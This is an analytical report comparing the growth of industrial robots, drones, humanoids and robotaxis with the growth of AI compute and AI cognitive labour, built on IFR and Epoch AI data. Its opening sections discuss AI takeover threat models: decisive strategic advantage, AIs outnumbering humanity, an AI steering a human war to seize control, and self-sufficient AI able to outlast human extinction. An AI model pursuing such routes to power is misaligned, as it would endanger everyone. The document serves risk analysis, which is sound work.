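# The growth of robots and other automated machines compared with the growth of AI compute and AI cognitive labour

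## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

The number of industrial robots is growing, but the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) is growing much faster. Factories around the world had about 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body. The computing capacity that new AI chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing even faster, because the models are improving as well as the chips.

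Researchers compare these growth rates because an AI thinks using chips but needs machines or people to move anything in the physical world. If chips keep multiplying much faster than machines, AI could for some years plan far more than it can carry out. That affects how quickly AI could transform industry, and how soon an AI, or a group of people controlling one, could become powerful enough to overcome everyone else.

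### From growth rates to doubling times

Percentages and multiples are awkward to compare, so it helps to turn both into doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year multiplies by (1 + g)^T in T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For robots g is 0.09, so T is 0.693 / 0.0862, or about eight years. For new AI compute, 2.5-fold growth means that 1 + g is 2.5, so T is 0.693 / 0.916, or about nine months. Eight years at these rates would double the robots and multiply the quarterly additions of compute about 1,500 times. That is an illustration of how fast the gap compounds, and a poor forecast, since neither rate has been steady. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry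 could expand. That works out at about 12 percent a year. Additions of AI compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023 before they slowed.

### Stock and flow

The robot figure is a stock, the number of machines in service at a given moment, while the compute figure is a flow, the amount that arrives in a given period. The equivalent flow for robots is the number that factories install each year, which rose 11 percent in 2025 to a little over 600,000. The stock rose by only about 400,000, so the rounded figures imply that about 200,000 old robots left service.

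The mismatch between stocks and flows matters little here, because AI compute grew much faster than robots on both measures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025, and that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. The corresponding figures for robots are 9 percent for the stock and 11 percent for new installations.

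The distinction between production and stock matters more for the future. If robot installations suddenly doubled to 1.2 million a year and retirements stayed the same, the stock would still grow by only about 20 percent in the first year, because it already contains 5 million older machines. A sharp change in production can therefore produce only a modest change in the stock for a while. The stock of AI chips responds faster because shipments from the last two years make up most of it.

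### Machines that act

Here, an actuator is a device that turns commands into physical action, such as a robot arm that welds car doors, a drone or a driverless taxi. (Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the single motor that moves a joint.) The federation's figure of 5 million covers only some of these devices, because it follows the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes. That definition excludes driverless cars and drones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025.

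A count of machines is also a poor measure of how much physical labour they can do, which depends on their hours and skill as well as their number. A robot that runs almost around the clock can work about five times as many hours as an employee on a 40-hour week. A humanoid robot that can only dance contributes almost nothing to a factory.

### Machines that think

AI compute is the total computing power of the chips that train and run AI. Because chips differ greatly in power, analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates this figure by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times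 as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

AI cognitive labour is the amount of thinking work that AI can do with that compute. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate how fast the part used for research is growing. They measure it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make an equal contribution. Each year, the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these changes amount to about 25-fold growth a year, so a company that can run 1,000 copies of a model this year could run 25,000 equally able copies next year. At that rate, the number of copies doubles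 about every two and a half months.

This estimate assumes that every gain in training and efficiency goes into running more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably understates growth, since developers could run smarter models instead of more copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 gives a smaller figure for a narrower measure. It put the growth of capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, which is still faster than the 2.6-fold growth of the underlying compute.

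The same difference in growth can produce very different ratios, depending on how growth is measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort, which comes from dividing annual growth of 2,400 percent by 4 percent. At 4 percent a year, human research effort doubles in about 18 years, and comparing doubling times gives a ratio closer to 80. Doubling times are the better guide to when one quantity will catch up with another.

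### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a level of technological and other advantages high enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The holder could be an AI, a company or a state. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. The entry also suggests that dominating a civilisation may be much harder than destroying it. Someone who can destroy a civilisation may still be unable to rule it, or to survive the response.

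The standard example of a decisive advantage is the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it is unclear whether that advantage was decisive. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its small arsenal and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. The dispute is partly about quantity, because a few hundred bombs might have been decisive even if a few of the same bombs were not.

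### The argument

The gap between the growth rates supports a claim about timing only when combined with several other premises, which writers on the subject rarely state together.

1. **Some routes to a decisive advantage need physical action on a large scale.** Examples are fighting a war, or running the mines, power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on. Whether an AI needs robots at all, when it might work through hacking, persuasion or hired people, is the test of this premise.
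2. **The machines that could do this are few, and their number grows slowly.** Counts of robots, driverless vehicles and drones test this for the present. For the future, the questions are how fast production could grow if demand jumped, and how fast robots could multiply if robots built them.
3. **AI cognitive labour grows fast.** The growth of AI compute, and of what models can do with it, tests this. Whether anyone can fairly set that growth beside a count of machines is a further question, and it concerns this premise and the one about machines equally.
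4. **More thinking cannot quickly make up for missing machines.** What limits output when thinking is abundant and machines are scarce is the test here.
5. **Therefore these routes open later than AI's thinking alone would allow.** How much later is the question about timing.

The conclusion that a shortage of robots will delay AI's effect on physical output depends on the usually unstated premise that thinking cannot make up for missing machines. If AI could redesign factories, or get ten times the work out of existing robots, the delay would be much shorter than the headline growth rates suggest. *The Industrial Explosion* expects abundant AI thinking to raise physical output before robots replace workers, by directing human labour better.

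The argument also leaves open how much physical action a route needs, which can matter more than how fast the number of robots grows. A route that needs 50,000 capable robots would use 1 percent of today's industrial stock, so the number of robots would hardly delay it, though their skill might. A route that needs 100 million robots requires 20 times today's stock. Reaching that number would take about 35 years at 9 percent growth a year. It would take a little over four years if the stock doubled every year, which Forethought tentatively estimates as the initial pace once robots can build robots.

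### Where the comparison comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. His argument did not address how those machines would be built. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) does, by separating three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI, with longer delays in the more physical loops. In the first, AI writes better software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. In the second, AI designs better chips, which take many months to reach production and accumulate in useful numbers. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

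*The Industrial Explosion* extends this reasoning to the whole of industry. It predicts that rapid physical growth will start after rapid growth in AI's abilities and will be slower at first. One reason is that AI can learn office work from plentiful documents and computer records, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A more important reason is that a developer can run millions of copies of a model once it is trained, whereas manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. Forethought presents the note as rough and its estimates as uncertain.

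Work on AI takeover reached the same gap by asking what an AI would need in order to win. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs no smarter than people could still be dangerous if they came to outnumber people and command more resources. Fast growth in compute makes it easy to imagine AIs outnumbering people, but it is harder to imagine them commanding more resources. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that war takes large investments in personnel and equipment, and thought AI looked better suited to productive work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, later replied in the same discussion that a takeover need not pit robots against humans. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies, and an AI might likewise advise one side in a human war and end up in charge.

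More recent writing again emphasises robots. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research agenda from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, describes current AI systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". It draws on *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposed that this dependence would end when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely if every human disappeared. Cotra thinks an AI would have to reach this milestone to drive humanity extinct and keep operating afterwards. Coefficient Giving adds that much less than a robot army might be enough for a catastrophe, for example if robots could run a biological laboratory without human help.

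People with opposite expectations can cite the same gap, as Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee do in their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee points out that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere six years before the debate and still have not, and that the driverless-taxi company Waymo has working technology but needs years to expand. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with human abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more cheap and reliable ones. Cotra argues that if robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor, rapid progress in AI will remove the main obstacle and make the robots that factories already produce useful. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and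 his median estimate is 50 years.

They disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which AI runs a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But it would require tens of millions of people to cooperate, and Lee doubts they would.

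## How fast are robots, driverless vehicles and drones growing in number?

Factories installed more industrial robots in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number in service grew no faster than in 2024. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), forecasts that annual installations will rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

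The 11 percent rise in installations in 2025 followed three flat years. *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives 552,946 installations for 2022, 541,302 for 2023 and 542,076 for 2024. Installations in 2025 were therefore only about 9 percent higher than in 2022, an average rise of under 3 percent a year. Practically all of the increase in 2025 came from China.

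Growth in the stock of industrial robots has slowed since 2018. The stock grew 15 percent that year, to 2.4 million, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). Growth averaged 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2024 and was 9 percent in 2024.

### How the IFR estimates the stock

Nobody goes round the world's factories counting robots. Suppliers report how many they install or ship each year, and the IFR adds up the last 12 years. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, explains the rule: every robot stays in service for 12 years and then leaves the stock at once. Japan is the exception, because its national association works out its own figure. For the rest of the world the calculation is

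S(t) = S(t − 1) + I(t) − I(t − 12)

where S(t) is the stock at the end of year t and I(t) is the number of robots that factories installed during that year.

Published installation figures for the 12 years from 2013 to 2024 add up to about 4.69 million industrial robots, less than 1 percent above the official stock of 4,663,698 at the end of 2024. The figures for 2013 to 2018 are from IFR's *Worldwide distribution of industrial robots* (2019).

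The assumption that robots last 12 years is the weak part of the estimate. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the true average might be nearer 15 years, but Müller expects the low-cost robots that have recently become popular to last less than five. The stock at the end of 2025 would be about 5.6 million if every robot lasted 15 years, and about 2.8 million if every robot lasted five. The five-year case is extreme, because low-cost robots are a recent arrival and older machines last much longer. The IFR sees no practical way to observe the real stock and plans to keep the 12-year assumption.

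Timing causes a smaller error. Some suppliers report shipments instead of installations, so the total may include robots that are still in a warehouse or waiting to be installed on a production line.

### The stock in 2029

We can use the same rule to project the stock, because the robots due to be retired by 2029 are already in the records. In 2025 factories added about 601,000 robots, and the 178,000 installed in 2013 dropped out of the count. The net gain was 423,000, or 9.1 percent of the previous stock, which matches the IFR's rounded figure.

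The IFR forecasts 655,000 new robots in 2026. The 221,000 robots from 2014 leave the stock that year, so it grows by 434,000 to 5.52 million. The IFR's release gives no figures for 2027 and 2028, so we fill in those years by assuming steady growth of 7.2 percent a year between its forecasts for 2026 and 2029.

| Year | Installed | Retired | Net gain | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
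| 2025 | 601,000 | 178,000 | 423,000 | 5.09 million | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 655,000 | 221,000 | 434,000 | 5.52 million | 8.5% |
| 2027 | 702,000 | 254,000 | 448,000 | 5.97 million | 8.1% |
| 2028 | 752,000 | 304,000 | 448,000 | 6.42 million | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 806,000 | 400,000 | 406,000 | 6.82 million | 6.3% |

So growth in the stock slows from about 9 percent in 2025 to about 6 percent in 2029, even though installations set a record every year. At 6.3 percent a year, the stock would take just over 11 years to double, instead of about eight.

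The slowdown is happening because robots installed during an earlier boom, when installations grew by 19 percent a year from 2013 to 2018, are reaching the end of their assumed 12-year life. Retirements equal about a third of new installations in 2026 and half in 2029. To keep the stock growing at 9 percent a year until 2029, factories would have to install nearly a million robots that year, about a quarter more than the IFR expects.

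The estimated slowdown depends on how long robots are assumed to last. With a 15-year service life, growth slips only from about 9.5 percent to 8 percent, because the robots that retire by 2029 date from 2011 to 2014, when installations were still low. But if a fifth of the robots that factories now install last only five years, about 110,000 more would leave service in 2029, and growth would fall to about 5 percent. Growth does not speed up before 2029 in any of these cases.

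The dip should be temporary. Installations hardly grew between 2018 and 2020, so retirements would level off in the early 2030s. Growth in the stock would then recover to about 7 percent if installations kept rising at their forecast pace. Whatever the service life, the stock eventually grows at the same rate as annual installations.

The IFR's forecasts have been fairly good, at least over a few years. In 2019 it forecast 583,520 installations for 2022, and the actual number was 5 percent lower. In 2025 it forecast 575,000 for that year, and the actual number was about 5 percent higher. Errors of that size would hardly change the table. But the IFR assumes that the market will develop much as it has before, so its forecasts don't show what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do far more kinds of work.

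The world's factories also have room for many more robots. The International Federation of Robotics counts an average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea, the highest ratio of any country. If factories everywhere matched South Korea's ratio, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots, seven times as many as now. Müller blames slow adoption partly on a shortage of system integrators, the specialist firms that combine robots, cameras and other equipment into a working production line.

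### Robots outside the factory

Other kinds of robot are growing faster. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025. These work for businesses and public services, mostly outside manufacturing. Nearly half, 117,500, move goods around places such as warehouses and hospitals, and sales of those rose 21 percent. Robots that guide visitors or let people attend meetings remotely are the next largest group, followed by floor cleaners.

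At 24 percent a year, sales double in a little over three years. Sales of household robots rose faster, by 37 percent to 34.2 million, and sales of surgical robots rose by 57 percent to 8,400.

These percentages are less reliable than the ones for industrial robots. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale the answers up to the whole industry, so the 250,000 is best read as a minimum. The sample changes from year to year, and the IFR strongly advises against comparing one report with another. Growth also varies widely. For 2024, the IFR reported a rise of only 9 percent in professional service robots and 11 percent in household robots.

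Adding service robots to industrial robots would count some machines twice. When a factory buys a robot arm on a self-driving base, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. The IFR's service robot release also covers only sales, so there is no stock figure to compare with the 5 million.

Denain and Rivière sort machines by body shape instead of by customer, which brings in drones and separates out the newest designs. Their estimates of world production in 2025, with doubling times from the trend between 2022 and 2025, are:

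- about 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every 98 months, which is 9 percent growth a year;
- about 33 million wheeled robots, doubling every 42 months, or 22 percent a year;
- about 16 million drones, doubling every 33 months, or 29 percent a year;
- about 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots), doubling every 10 months, or 2.3-fold a year;
- about 16,000 humanoids, doubling every 6 months, or fourfold a year.

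The wheeled robots are mostly vacuum cleaners, so this category largely overlaps with the IFR's household robots, and the two totals are close. The figure for arms dates from April 2026 and is about 5 percent below the number of installations the IFR later reported. The growth rates for arms differ more. The IFR counted 9 percent more installations in 2025 than in 2022, while a doubling time of 98 months implies a rise of about 29 percent over three years. Arms are the slowest-growing of the five groups at either rate.

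Quadrupeds are the best evidence that a new kind of robot can grow quickly in number because people have work for it. Production has risen from a few thousand a year, and customers use the machines for inspection, security and surveillance. Low prices have also helped. Chinese makers charge over 90 percent less than their American competitor Boston Dynamics, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600. One Chinese company, Unitree, makes about 40 percent of the world's quadrupeds. Even so, the world made seven times as many industrial arms as quadrupeds in 2025.

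### Driverless taxis

Fleets of driverless taxis are also growing quickly from a low level. Waymo had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, and a software recall of its cars in December 2025 covered 3,067. The fleet therefore roughly doubled in seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.4-fold in a year. Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go service, reported more than 1,000 driverless vehicles worldwide in 2025.

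These figures are stocks, unlike the production figures for most other machines here, so they can be compared directly with the 5 million industrial robots, and they are tiny by comparison. Waymo added about 1,500 cars in seven months, but a large car factory can build that many in a couple of days. Factors other than car supply limit these fleets, such as testing the software in each new city, getting permission from regulators and setting up depots.

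### Drones

The world makes far more drones than industrial robots, and drone output grows about three times as fast in percentage terms. The war in Ukraine has driven much of the recent growth in military drones. The industry that makes first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, began in small workshops. Denain and Rivière put its output at more than 2 million a year.

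The Russian and Ukrainian governments have reported higher growth rates for their own forces. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that the Russian military had received about 140,000 drones in 2023, and in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million in 2024. At face value, this is a more than tenfold rise in a year, but the two figures may not be measures of the same thing, and a government at war has reason to exaggerate. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year, which would be a threefold rise.

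Drones produced on this scale do not accumulate the way installed robots do. Many FPV drones carry explosives and destroy themselves on their first successful flight, and others crash or are lost to jamming. When production is steady, the number of machines in existence equals yearly output multiplied by service life in years. If an FPV drone lasts an average of one month from factory to destruction, an output of 2 million a year sustains a stock of only about 170,000. Industrial robots with a 12-year life need an output of only about 14,000 a year to sustain the same stock. Unless drones are stockpiled, the number ready for use on any given day can therefore be much smaller than yearly output.

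In Denain and Rivière's report, extending current trends to 2031 gives "a world with" about 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. Those numbers fit the total that makers will have produced by then rather than one year's output, since annual output of 16 million drones, doubling every 33 months, would reach about 73 million in 2031. Many of the 312 million drones would no longer exist by then.

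### How many humanoids?

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,000 to more than 40,000. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports three of these estimates. Two market-research firms counted shipments worldwide, with Smart Analytics Global finding 19,100 and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group, counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

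A third research firm, IDC, put worldwide humanoid robot shipments at nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The highest figure comes from another Chinese body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, which reported that China shipped more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

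Two figures of about 19,000 humanoid robots count different things. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives 19,000 as IDC's figure for China. Koetsier, describing the same data, reports that Chinese makers supplied 95 percent of the world's humanoids and Chinese customers bought about 78 percent. IDC's 19,000 must therefore be the robots that went to customers in China, while Smart Analytics Global's 19,100 is a worldwide count.

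The counts for 2026 still differ when limited to robots from Chinese makers. IDC's data imply about 24,000, while the alliance's figure is more than 30,000 and the committee's is more than 40,000. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. For 2025 the IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoids, less than half of Denain and Rivière's 16,000, because it left out machines under 140 centimetres tall and those meant for research or entertainment. The two highest counts for 2026 also come from groups that exist to promote the Chinese industry. The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 seems safer to use, though it may miss smaller makers.

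All of the counts are consistent with very fast growth. Counterpoint's figure is almost four times its figure for the first half of 2025, and IDC's is 5.3 times its own. These increases imply a doubling every five to six months, in line with the earlier trend. IDC puts the average price at just under $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier.

Most humanoids do not yet do a job that a person would otherwise have to do. About 69 percent of those in IDC's count went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier. The number that went elsewhere, including to factories, shops, warehouses and tourist sites, grew much faster than the total. IDC's numbers imply that it rose from fewer than 1,000 to nearly 8,000, which is still only about the number of ordinary industrial robots that the world's factories install in five days.

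Accounts of how well humanoid robots work vary. The committee's report describes routine deployment at scale, and Tao and Zhang describe a humanoid, Tien Kung 3.0, that can read a work order, find its way to an electrical cabinet and inspect it. Its maker has such robots working in several Chinese provinces. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports the same shipment figure and says the factory lines where the robots work are trials. The IFR finds that most uses are still specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. It sees no strong business case yet, especially in industry.

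A count of humanoids would miss robots with other shapes, which have produced some of the more convincing results. At the Beijing robot show where the committee released its report, the company Robot++ exhibited machines that cling to steel walls with magnets. An engineer there told Tao and Zhang that the machines can grind and inspect the welds of a large spherical tank in four days, without scaffolding, while people need 15 days to a month.

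### Why fast growth from a tiny base predicts little

If production of humanoids kept doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year, they would soon be the most important machines on the list. Production would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to more than 600,000, the current level of industrial robot installations, in about 2028, and to about 16 million a year by 2030. But IDC, whose figures show the fastest growth, expects shipments of a little over 750,000 in 2030, about a twentieth as many. Factories would install more industrial robots than that in 2030 if the IFR's forecast trend continued.

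IDC's caution makes sense partly because the percentages are based on a small number of machines. To double output from 16,000, makers had to find parts, workers and buyers for another 16,000 robots, about as many as the industrial robot industry makes in 10 days. Doubling output from 8 million to 16 million would require doing the same for another 8 million robots, with a supply chain that does not exist today.

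The other reason is that the buyers include laboratories and exhibition halls, which want only a few humanoids each. Their demand is weak evidence of how many a warehouse would buy if the robots could do the work. Denain and Rivière call the present growth "anomalous" for this reason, and trust the trend for quadrupeds more. Demand from laboratories could run out before industry starts buying, or a jump in ability could lead to purchases far larger than anything in the current trend. In both cases the doubling time of the last three years is a poor guide to future growth.

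Growth can depart from its past trend even in a large industry. Industrial robot installations rose by 19 percent a year in the five years to 2018, when they reached 422,000, or 26 times the size of the humanoid market in 2025. At that rate, they would have reached 1.4 million in 2025, but the actual number was 0.6 million.

Denain and Rivière note that humanoids are scaling faster than many products did at a similar stage, and that makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines because demand has not yet required them. Early growth shows that companies can design the machines, find suppliers and cut prices, but not how many customers will want them for ordinary work.

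### Stocks and annual production

The table lists machines in service separately from machines produced or sold in a year. The rows for robotic arms and industrial robots overlap, as do those for wheeled robots and household robots. The growth rates for industrial robots and for the IFR's service and household robots are for 2025 alone, while those from Denain and Rivière are averages for 2022 to 2025.

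| Machines | Number | Growth a year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In service (stock)** | | | | |
| Industrial robots, end of 2025 | 5 million | 9% | 8 years | IFR |
| Waymo driverless taxis, December 2025 | about 3,000 | 3.4-fold | 7 months | Waymo's fleet and recall figures |
| **Produced, sold or installed in 2025 (flow)** | | | | |
| Industrial robots | just over 600,000 | 11% | 6.6 years | IFR |
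| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 9% | 8 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | 24% | 3.2 years | IFR |
| Household robots | 34.2 million | 37% | 2.2 years | IFR |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 22% | 3.5 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Drones | 16 million | 29% | 2.7 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2.3-fold | 10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | fourfold | 6 months | Denain and Rivière |

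## How fast are AI compute and AI cognitive labour growing?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. At 9 percent growth a year, the number of industrial robots in the world would take almost 13 years to triple. The amount of work AI can do with its chips is harder to measure, but the 2026 data suggest it is growing around 20-fold a year for work of a fixed standard.

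### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. It splits Nvidia's revenue between chip models, using company statements and analysts' reports. For example, it attributes about 80 percent of the total for 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and the similar H200. It then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90 percent range of 356,000 to 501,000.

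The estimates for other makers are weaker. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and calls its ranges for that company "relatively unprincipled". Growth rates are more reliable than totals. If Epoch AI always assumed a price 10 percent too low, it would overcount chips by the same proportion every quarter, so the quarterly growth rate would still be correct.

These figures count chips sold, and a chip does no work until someone installs it. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six months, only about 12 million were. Compute is growing so fast that even the three-month delay lowers the count by a fifth. Counts of industrial robots have the same problem, but a three-month delay changes the stock by only about 2 percent.

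Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly compute sales. Its earlier fit, for 2022 to 2025, gave 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. This figure measures growth in the compute sold each quarter, although Epoch AI presents it as growth in the total computing capacity available.

The current figure of 2.5-fold a year comes from a newer fit by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). The fit starts in 2024, so it leaves out the 2023 surge. Epoch AI's quarterly entries add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, an almost sixfold increase.

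Gaps in the data may also have raised the 3.3-fold figure a little. Epoch AI's data on AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024, so their chips seem to appear all at once. Epoch AI expects this to have a minimal effect on the trend, but the three companies supplied about a fifth of the compute in its late-2024 data. Sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 3.6 times those of a year earlier with them included, and 2.9 times without them.

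### Why the stock has grown faster than sales

The stock of AI compute grew faster than sales in 2025 because a stock can outgrow its own additions for a while if it starts small. Ignoring retirements, which are negligible for AI chips so far, the stock multiplies each year by

1 + (new compute this year / stock at the start of the year)

The surge of 2023 and 2024 made the numerator of that fraction much larger than the denominator. The stock was only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and buyers added 5.3 million during 2024.

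The table adds up Epoch AI's entries for 2023 and 2024 and applies its estimate that sales grew 2.7-fold in 2025. After that, sales are assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year. The stock includes only chips sold since 2022. Its total for 2025 is slightly above Epoch AI's rounded figure of 20 million.

| Year | New compute (million H100-equivalents) | Growth | Stock at end of year (million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
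| 2023 | 1.3 | | 1.6 | |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1-fold | 6.9 | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 14 | 2.7-fold | 21 | 3.1-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 36 | 2.5-fold | 57 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 (projected) | 90 | 2.5-fold | 147 | 2.6-fold |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will fall towards the same rate. A decline from threefold to about 2.6-fold over the next two years would therefore be a delayed effect of the slowdown that followed 2023, rather than a sign of new trouble in the chip industry.

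### Is growth slowing?

Growth has slowed since 2023, but 2023 was unusual. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out, and Nvidia was starting to sell the H100 in volume. The computing power of all installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The current growth of 2.5-fold a year looks like a return to that longer-term pace.

Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is now falling below 2.5-fold, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

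Lulls like this have happened before. Compute grows partly because spending rises and partly because chips do more per dollar, and chips improve in steps. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average since 2023 is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Growth estimates will tend to be too low if their data end just before a new generation of chips arrives.

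A single quarter can also overstate growth, as Google's chips show. Venkat Somala and Josh You report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000. But Epoch AI's older entries show about 780,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 0.8 million H100s. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Google received hardly more chips than a year earlier, and their combined computing power grew about 2.5-fold, in line with the industry's trend.

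The best estimate is therefore still that new compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Sales of Rubin chips over the next few quarters should show whether that is too high.

### From compute to work

To see how much thinking AI can do, we can treat its cognitive labour as a product of four things:

L = C × h × m × q

- C is compute, the peak number of operations the chips can perform.
- h is the useful output that the hardware delivers per unit of compute when it runs a given model.
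- m is the efficiency of the models, meaning how little computing a model of fixed ability needs to finish a task.
- q is capability, or how much more a better model can achieve, including work that no earlier model could do.

The first three determine how many tasks of a fixed standard AI can complete. Capability has no natural unit, so it is best left out of the arithmetic at first.

**Compute and hardware.** Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at 4.6-fold and growth in compute at 2.6-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives growth of about 1.8-fold in h, the capacity per unit of compute. Li's capacity estimate uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which includes a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its speed.

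An AI agent keeps returning to a long record of what it has read and done, so the system saves the results of processing that record to avoid repeating the work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, explains that these saved results fill up the chips' fast memory and often have to move between machines. A chip with more memory and faster links can therefore run more agents than another with the same peak speed.

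**Models.** David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity, to get 60-fold annual growth in AI's output, would count some improvements twice. Costs fall partly because hardware gets more useful output from each unit of compute, which the 4.6-fold figure already includes. They also fall because each unit of compute gets cheaper, which lets buyers afford more chips, and those chips are already in the count of compute.

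Each year, chips deliver about 1.49 times as much compute per dollar and 1.8 times as much useful output per unit of compute. Dividing the 13-fold fall by these two hardware gains avoids the double counting and leaves a gain of about 4.9-fold a year from more efficient models.

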